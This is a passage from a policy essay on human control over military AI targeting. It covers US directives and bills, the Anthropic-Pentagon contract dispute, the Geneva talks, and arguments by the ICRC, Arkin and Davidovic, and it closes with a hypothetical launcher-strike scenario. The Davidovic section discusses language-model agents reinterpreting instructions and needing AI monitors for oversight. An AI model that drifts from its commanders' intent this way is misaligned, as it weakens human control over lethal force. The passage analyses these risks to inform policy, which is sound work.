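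Other cases are less clear. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. Just Security asks whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. The directive rules out treating a general class, such as one model of tank, as a specific group, but it doesn't settle what happens when a specific group breaks up. A separate rule helps a little, because it requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't finish its task within the time and area that the commander intended. A commander who sets a small area and a short time therefore restricts the swarm more than the definition does.

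The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the basic requirement to design for human judgment.

### A revision that has not appeared

Three American policy documents changed, or were due to change, in 2026. In the January AI strategy, Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

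The second change came from the president. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders can examine only the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it.

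The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It covers all AI in national security work, including fusion and recommendation, and requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and orders standard methods for testing AI, but doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. It also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without identifying them.

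A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to ask Hegseth how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems, which the present directive leaves out (Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether an adversary might provoke an accident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him shortly afterwards.

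The third document is the joint doctrine on targeting, which sets out how American staffs choose and strike targets and so covers recommendation directly. Only the 2018 edition is public. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revision in April without announcing it. The revision reportedly describes a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

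The quoted phrase is too short to support Wondrasek's conclusion that the new wording ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. An AI initiates an action when it fires a missile, but also when it sends a drone to take a second look at the launcher. Doctrine doesn't cancel the directive either, so a weapon that selected its own targets would still need senior approval unless it was exempt. The surrounding text would probably show which actions the Pentagon meant, which is a good reason to release it.

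### Two texts in Congress

Both armed services committees included provisions on military AI in their drafts of the 2027 annual defence bill. The House draft would close the gap that matters most for fusion. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft names operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage.

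Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He told the magazine that planners used to ask software how to destroy a given target and now also ask it which targets to attack. Specialists on a conventional staff check each other's work, but a single program whose reasoning nobody can inspect may replace several of them. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the software improved. The House draft largely leaves those limits to the Pentagon, which would write the guidelines and could make them strict or repeat the vague term "appropriate".

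The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June and put more of the substance into the law itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon has said it can't tell whether AI played a part in its 2024 strikes in Iraq, an answer it could no longer give with such records. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

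As well as covering weapons, the Senate draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reports, but the draft doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work as intended. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

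Turning existing policy into law might have the strongest effect, because the defence secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress but not a statute. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, added a provision to write Directive 3000.09 into statute, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But a law could become outdated. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date six months after its adoption. Congress could address both problems by putting a few lasting duties into law, such as keeping records and reporting accidents, and leaving technical standards to the annual review. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the Pentagon's revision, but that Congress could usefully establish in law that people make the decision to use force.

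None of this was law in early December. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering what to include in the defence bill, including stricter controls on AI chip exports. Congress can still change or drop the AI provisions before the president signs a final text.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While officials and legislators argued over public rules, Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. After the January strategy, the Pentagon asked the company to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented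 coercive actions", including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. It said its limits in these two areas had not obstructed any military mission, and it continued to support other uses in defence. Supporters add that no company should have to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.

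The Pentagon replied that elected governments and their commanders decide how to use force, within the law, and that a company should have no veto over an operation. It also said that it had no plans to use the models for either purpose. It worried about depending on a supplier that could refuse a use, because that supplier might also withdraw or alter its software during a war. Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic", according to the CNN report.

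The Pentagon has good reason to want no outsider able to switch off software that troops depend on. A warning period before any withdrawal would have met much of that concern. The Pentagon's assurance that it would stay within the law is weaker than it seems, because the law of war does not ban autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite or waive much of its own directive. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that a contract protects nobody if the buyer can turn to a competitor that sets fewer conditions.

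The disputed limits also did not apply to most of the kill chain. Anthropic's ban covered weapons that act without a person. It did not stop Maven's users from having Claude search and summarise intelligence in the war with Iran, as the press reported they did. Even if Anthropic had won the dispute completely, an officer could still have approved a Claude-assisted target every few seconds.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, and the first rulings differed. In late March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge to the supply-chain designation, declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. Both rulings were interim and concerned the government's treatment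 of a supplier, not what limits military AI should have. The San Francisco judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude.

President Trump's June memorandum took the Pentagon's side. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block AI that the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that observers largely regard the clause as a response to Anthropic. The clause makes another contractual limit like Anthropic's unlikely, whatever the courts decide.

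### The weapons conference in Geneva

International talks have dealt almost entirely with weapons themselves. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

The legal news site Jurist reports that states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026. They instead told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it is binding once the text is finished.

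Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. They and most other governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not made for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology, and also objected to the procedure.

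Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts now have a text to produce and a date, but the United States and Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Countries that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

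Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not restrict data fusion. United Nations guidance describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A ban based on that description would cover a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself, but not a headquarters where software proposes 5,000 targets a day and people approve them, unless the treaty also specified what approval must involve. The Red Cross's phrase "meaningful human control" could support such a requirement, but governments have not agreed on what it means.

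The voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has a wider scope. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It commits them to measures such as training users and testing systems, but has no means of enforcement.

### British policy

Britain words its standard differently, as "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The Cove takes the phrase from JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. JSP 936 sets rules for AI throughout British defence, so it covers software that fuses intelligence or recommends a target as well as the weapon that hits it. In a 2022 policy statement, the ministry ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate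 human involvement".

The British rules therefore cover earlier stages of the kill chain than the American directive does, but they are no more exact about what a person must do. Approving a target in ten seconds could count as oversight under the British rules or as judgment under the American directive, and an inspector could not use either term to show that ten seconds was too short. The difference in scope would matter most in a joint headquarters, where a British officer may have to account for her use of a shared system that the American directive does not cover.

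### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to a common rule on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

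The two promises differ in how much they cover. "Informing" a decision includes early warning, where software combines satellite and radar reports to assess whether an attack is under way. The Biden-Xi agreement covers only the decision itself, so a leader could follow its wording while relying completely on software to determine that missiles were on their way.

American rules show the same difference. Under Biden, a framework for AI in national security forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. In his June 2026 memorandum, President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on the subject "and associated guidance", which would include that framework. A policy statement that Congress put into the defence act for 2025 still supports the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order, but that principle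 concerns carrying out the order more than the information behind it.

The Senate's draft for 2027 would write part of this into law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to cover in a separate bill. It also seems to leave out early warning, so such a ban would not have applied to the Soviet satellite system that gave a false alarm in 1983.

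## How much human control to keep

For conventional strikes, as for nuclear ones, the question is whether humans should control only the final decision or also the information behind it. Some people want a human to approve every attack. Others object to software much earlier in the kill chain, and a few think that requiring human approval sometimes leads to more deaths than it prevents. These groups disagree less about the easy cases. Hardly anyone wants a sailor to have to approve each shot at a missile five seconds away, or software to choose a country's targets alone.

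### A person approves each attack

In the strict form of this view, a person must approve each attack and have enough time and information to refuse it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots come closest to this position, though both accept exceptions. In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) insisted that no technology should take the conduct of war beyond human control.

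ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal reasons for limiting autonomous weapons. Under the law of war, whether a strike is lawful depends on facts about particular people and things at that moment, such as whether soldiers are using a house or whether a fighter has just surrendered. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what will trigger it, so she has to judge in advance every strike it could make, throughout its area and for as long as it is active. She can do that only if the possibilities are few. The ICRC would therefore let such weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, because their status doesn't change the way a house's can when soldiers leave it. It would also allow their use only in places without civilians and within limits on area, time and number of strikes.

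The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user can't predict and those that target people. It does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, as Gisel, an ICRC official quoted in Al-Monitor (2026), stressed. Stop Killer Robots would also ban weapons whose area, duration or type of target can change during an operation without human approval. Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded Stop Killer Robots, agrees that "absolute human control is not required" but wants people to exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it.

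When software only recommends targets, the standard for human control is how well a person checks a recommendation before approving it. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC warns that an officer who attacks solely on the software's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". It says she should compare the output with all other information reasonably available. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to allow time for thought. It wants screens to show how old the data are and let users challenge a result. It accepts that such software can spare civilians, for example by tracking where they are or helping to choose a less destructive weapon.

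Human approval can fail even under good conditions. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos was present, well trained and free to refuse, and he trusted the men who reported to him. The snipers and gunners agreed that somebody was moving, but their agreement was weak evidence of who it was.

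Ramos thinks software that fused the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision, using what the software reports. Supporters of human approval can add that they promised only a system that holds fire unless someone consents, not perfect judgement.

### The commander sets the limits

Defenders of current US policy say the essential judgement is the one a commander makes before the weapon is used. The commander decides what the operation is for, where and for how long a weapon may operate, what it may attack and how much harm is acceptable, and then answers for the result. Whether anyone also approves each shot depends on the circumstances. Armies have always delegated this way. An officer who orders an artillery barrage doesn't choose what each shell will hit, and one who sends out a patrol doesn't approve each of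 its shots. Even the ICRC agrees that a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon.

The commander's knowledge goes out of date while the weapon is still active. Stop Killer Robots argues on its website that the operator then no longer determines where, when or against what the weapon uses force, and that it is hard to find out why a mistake happened. Human Rights Watch adds that how well preset limits work depends on their quality and on how far ahead they were set. If the chance that civilians enter an area is 1 per cent a minute, the chance that they have arrived is about 10 per cent ten minutes after the commander last checked, and 45 per cent after an hour. A weapon that detects only armoured vehicles might miss a column of refugees that a patrol would notice.

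A commander can limit an approval to ten minutes instead of an hour, or keep a drone over the area. These are good safeguards when commanders use them. American policy calls for "appropriate" judgment but doesn't limit how long an approval lasts, so the protection depends largely on who is in command and how rushed they are.

### Automatic defence within fixed limits

A narrower position is that systems may fire automatically only at incoming weapons, within limits people set beforehand and with someone watching who can stop the firing. This position has the widest support because it describes most current practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present. Many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close combat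 on the ground, thinks they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little else to hit.

Such limits tend to loosen. Human Rights Watch compares autonomous weapons with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Supporters of cluster munitions often argued that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but armies that owned them repeatedly used them in towns. The ICRC sees a similar trend in autonomous weapons, as armed forces add new types of target and buy loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to attack. A software update or a change in doctrine can make an existing weapon autonomous.

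This argument supports making the limits hard to change more than it supports taking automatic guns off ships that face missiles. A mechanical stop that prevents a gun from pointing at the shore is harder to remove than a menu setting. The rule should also specify what the weapon may shoot at, because "defence" can be read broadly enough to include bombing a launcher before it fires or the factory that built it.

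### Whoever makes fewer wrongful attacks

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He argued that robots could behave better because they have no fear or anger and don't have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire until they are certain. They can also combine more sources than a soldier can, and they don't have to distort the evidence the way investigators thought a member of the Vincennes's crew had done to fit what he expected. By this reasoning, if tests show that robots commit fewer violations of the laws of war than soldiers in the same situation, insisting on soldiers means accepting more unlawful deaths.

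Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks every proposed shot against coded rules and blocks any they don't permit. He did not think existing robots met his standard, and later supported a moratorium until they did. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis took up the argument in *The Future of War* (2020). An article in The Nation on the dangers of such weapons lists their supporters' main claims, which are that the weapons will be faster and more accurate than people and won't rape or take revenge. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that human drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and cause mistakes.

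Some critics would object even if the robots were more accurate. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2025) argues that the use of force needs human emotion as well as judgement. A soldier who feels no rage may be safer, but if he also feels no pity, he will never spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. Stop Killer Robots holds that processing people through sensors reduces them to objects, whether they are civilians or soldiers. Arkin's side can answer that the victims of a massacre gain nothing from their killers being human. Test results will not settle this disagreement, but it matters much less when the target is a missile or an empty launcher.

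Arkin's standard is also hard to test. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 is wrongful, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. By then the enemy may have changed its behaviour, and the ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a war begins. The governor can also check a strike only against the fused picture, so if the database lists a school as part of a naval base, a strike on the school will pass.

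The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose a human staff makes 100 attacks a day and 10 per cent are wrongful, while software makes 500 and 4 per cent are wrongful. The software has a lower error rate but causes 20 wrongful attacks a day instead of ten. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement by the British campaign group Article 36, argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered. A fair version of Arkin's test would have to count total harm.

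### No language-model agents in lethal data fusion

The four positions so far mostly concern who decides to fire. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that a language-model agent can displace human judgement long before the decision to fire.

1. People want human judgement in the kill chain for different reasons: safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions. All of these require at least that a person's judgement help to explain and justify why a particular target was hit.
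2. Two things mainly determine which target is hit: the aims of the mission, and the data that identify the targets and the weapons available.
3. A language-model agent processes both. It decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. It interprets ambiguous reports, breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones, and changes its standards in the light of what it remembers.
4. The agent thereby takes over choices about what to believe and what matters morally, which people would otherwise have made.
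5. The person who approves the strike judges only what the agent selected, so her judgement no longer does enough to explain the result.
6. If ethical use requires human judgement, then armed forces can't justifiably use such agents to fuse data for lethal decisions, now or in the foreseeable future.

The third step separates these agents from older software. An engineer can program a conventional system to alert an officer whenever its confidence falls below 90 per cent. An agent may have the same instruction, but if a language model controls the process, the model also interprets it. Goals change in a similar way. An agent told to keep control of the air over one sector might set itself separate tasks for surveillance, identifying threats and interception, and reorder them when a new radar track appears, which changes what the commander's order means in practice without changing its wording.

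One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that people exercised their judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She agrees that a human needn't act at every step, but argues that an agent that rewrites its plan and draws on its own memory can end up so far from its developers' and commander's intentions that those intentions no longer explain what it did. How far is too far is still an open question, which she calls one of the most important in the debate.

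She takes the possibility of human supervision more seriously. Real supervision would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgement, but an agent makes too many small decisions for a person to follow as they happen. Another AI system would have to monitor the agent and interpret its behaviour. The humans would then be judging whether that monitor works, rather than whether the vehicle is a launcher.

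The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun used, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor signs the charge in good faith. The officer's omission explains why an innocent person was charged far more than the prosecutor's signature does.

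The comparison works well for omissions, which a reviewer can't see on her screen. But the police officer in it is human, and commanders have always depended on staff who decide which reports to pass on, so such filtering alone can't make a strike unjustifiable. The suspect is protected because a court can question the officer and a defence lawyer can look for the alibi. Braga and colleagues' design for the Brazilian armed forces provides part of this protection by requiring a justification for each recommendation that can be traced to the sources the agent consulted. The justification shows what the agent used but not what it left out. An analyst who searched the same records without seeing the agent's selection could look for those omissions, as the defence lawyer does, though this would take up some of the time the agent had saved.

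Davidovic rejects a ban on language-model agents in data fusion and battle management as unrealistic, because armed forces are already investing in them, but she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. She argues instead for relying less on human judgement as a safeguard wherever it can't work, since a nominal approval is "window dressing" that distracts from better protections. She recommends new ways of testing agents, including together with their human users, and stronger oversight, with some controls that no language model interprets, such as a fixed block on firing within 200 metres of a listed hospital. She also wants limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, which would depend on why people wanted that judgement.

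These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the agents can't be justified. Someone who cares only about safety could accept Davidovic's first five steps, give up the requirement of human judgement instead of the agent, and reach a position close to Arkin's. The argument is most convincing to people who value human judgement for the sake of responsibility or dignity.

Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that decision-support systems may undermine human judgement as much as autonomous weapons do. Article 36 wants states to stop using any AI-driven system as a basis for recommending targets until international rules exist. This would cover image classifiers as well as AI agents.

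### Whether review reduces error

The experiments on human review partly support both sides, since people catch some of a machine's errors but miss many. How many they catch depends largely on whether they have independent evidence. Suppose software is wrong about 5 per cent of its targets. A reviewer who checks them against independent evidence and misses 60 per cent of the errors reduces the error rate to 3 per cent. If she sees only the material that the software selected and misses 95 per cent of the errors, the rate is still 4.75 per cent.

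The ICRC asks for the first case, and Davidovic describes the second. An army could find out which it has by planting known errors in an exercise and comparing how well reviewers catch them with and without the ability to search the original records. If independent access made little difference, the case for having a person approve each attack would have to rest on responsibility and dignity. If it made a large difference, Davidovic's argument would be much weaker as an argument about safety.

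### Whether a rival's speed leaves a choice

Officials who want faster decisions argue that an army that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. This argument is convincing when the enemy determines how quickly the army must act, but much weaker when the army is attacking on its own schedule.

Even where the enemy sets the pace, a commander can estimate the harm that comes from acting quickly. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, 80 on real launchers and 20 on lorries or buses. Striking at once destroys all 100. A three-minute check stops 12 of the 20 mistakes, but each launcher has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any minute, so about 11 of the 80 escape. The check may not be worthwhile if each launcher is about to fire at a city, but it is if most of them are parked for the night.

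Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial intelligence* warns that trying to fight faster than people can think invites arms races and unwanted escalation. Two rivals might both prefer to keep human approval, but an agreement to do so would be hard to verify because neither can see the other's settings and either could change its own in seconds. Even so, a country doesn't have to copy its rival everywhere. If the rival removes human approval from its bombing plans, it may simply hit more wrong targets, and a country that copied it would make the same mistakes.

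### Who answers for a mistake

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is unfair to hold programmers responsible for behaviour they could not predict, or commanders for choices they did not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that if a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each wrongful death, it is unethical to use a weapon when nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Zampaglione and colleagues describe a related "accountability gap", which they consider especially likely when agents help to manage a battle, because the parts of a complex system can interact in ways that nobody programmed. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks in March, holds that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

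Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior officer can accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The victims' families and the courts would then know whom to hold liable, and the officer may be more careful about what she deploys. But accepting liability is different from deserving blame, and an officer who accepts it for a system she can't predict is more like an insurer than a wrongdoer.

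Human approval doesn't guarantee that blame will fall fairly either. Ramos told his commander at once that the mistaken order to fire was his decision and his responsibility, and he did have real control over it. An officer who approves a target every few seconds has very little control. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and similarly the nearest human takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails. Blaming her can then shield the general who set the pace and the officials who left the database out of date.

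The Minab case suggests that responsibility often goes unassigned because records and the willingness to assign it are lacking. According to published accounts, people entered the label, reviewed it without correcting it and bypassed the alerts, so there are several human decisions to examine. A log of who saw what, and when, would help more in assigning responsibility than requiring another signature. Such a log is necessary for a language-model agent but may not be enough, because it can record each step without showing why the model gave one report more weight than another.

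### Reversible and lethal acts

Most people would hold a lethal act to a higher standard than one they can undo. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, treats lethality and the degree of automation as separate dimensions. Its researchers expected support to be lowest when a machine uses lethal force with full autonomy. Distinguishing lethal acts from reversible ones also makes practical sense, since a network defender can reconnect a laptop within minutes if it was cut off by mistake.

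Whether an act can be undone is often a matter of degree. The ICRC asks for human judgement in decisions about detention as well as attacks, because a prisoner can be freed but doesn't get the lost months back. Even sending a drone to another road, which seems easy to reverse, can have lasting effects, because nobody will see what happened on the first road in the meantime, and what the drone films on the second may lead to a strike. The standard for such an act should depend partly on what it leads to and on whether anyone will review it before the irreversible step. The strongest part of Davidovic's case is that the agent's most important choices may each look harmless when it makes them.

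### A launcher with four minutes left

Suppose a commander has told an agent to find rocket launchers that threaten a base. The agent detects a radar track leaving the road and, without asking, redirects a drone that was watching a bridge. Six minutes later, the drone films a vehicle beside a building. A vision model labels the vehicle a rocket launcher with a score of 93 per cent. The agent links the vehicle to an intercepted call about a "delivery", estimates that the crew will fire in four minutes, and recommends an artillery strike. The shells would land 90 seconds after the officer on duty approved the strike, so the officer has two and a half minutes to decide.

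| Position | Moving the drone | Identifying the launcher | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Agent may do it | Agent suggests, officer checks other evidence | Only if she can check enough in time |
| The commander sets the limits | Agent, within its orders | Tested software | Officer may approve quickly if the strike fits the commander's limits |
| Automatic defence only | Agent may do it | Agent suggests | A person decides; only shooting down the rockets is automatic |
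| Fewer wrongful attacks | Whichever has the better record | Whichever has the better record | Officer, until tests favour the machine |
| No language-model agents | A person or conventional software | Analysts and conventional software | Officer, on evidence the agent did not select |

Supporters of individual approval would say that two and a half minutes is enough to watch the original video and perhaps rule out a crane lorry. A rocket launcher is presumably military by nature, so identifying the vehicle would settle whether it is a lawful target. The building is harder to judge because the officer can't find out who is inside in the time left. If she has no other information about it, she should probably refuse. Under the American approach, she could approve the strike within seconds if the commander had already decided how close to buildings a strike may land. The commander would then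 be responsible for that decision.

Those who accept only automatic defence would let the base's interceptors fire by themselves but treat the strike as an attack. The interceptors also change how sure the officer needs to be. Suppose the rockets would kill 20 people at an undefended base, and a strike on the wrong vehicle would kill six. Counting only those lives, the strike is worthwhile if the probability of a launcher about to fire exceeds 23 per cent. If interceptors stop four rockets in five, the expected loss at the base falls to four, and the probability has to exceed 60 per cent. (The law doesn't let her simply add up soldiers and civilians, and the sum leaves out the launcher's crew and any later salvo.)

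Arkin's test cannot be applied yet, because nobody has published how often such an agent is wrong in cases like this one. The 93 per cent score applies to the picture, not to the whole chain of inference that ends with a launch in four minutes.

Davidovic would object that the agent had narrowed the officer's choice before she saw anything. It had treated the track as relevant and the bridge as irrelevant, and had linked the phone call to the vehicle. It also estimated that she had four minutes. If she has 40, there is time for every check she wants, so she should examine the evidence for the deadline as carefully as the label. Without the agent, though, the staff might not have found the launcher until it had fired its rockets.

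Some of the pressure comes from the design. If the agent had alerted the officer when it moved the drone, she would have had another six minutes to look up the phone call and question the move. Her staff could have checked the buildings in the area the day before, replacing a ten-minute search with a quick look at a map. A second analyst could have spent those six minutes looking for reasons the vehicle might not be a launcher, starting with the records the agent had not used.
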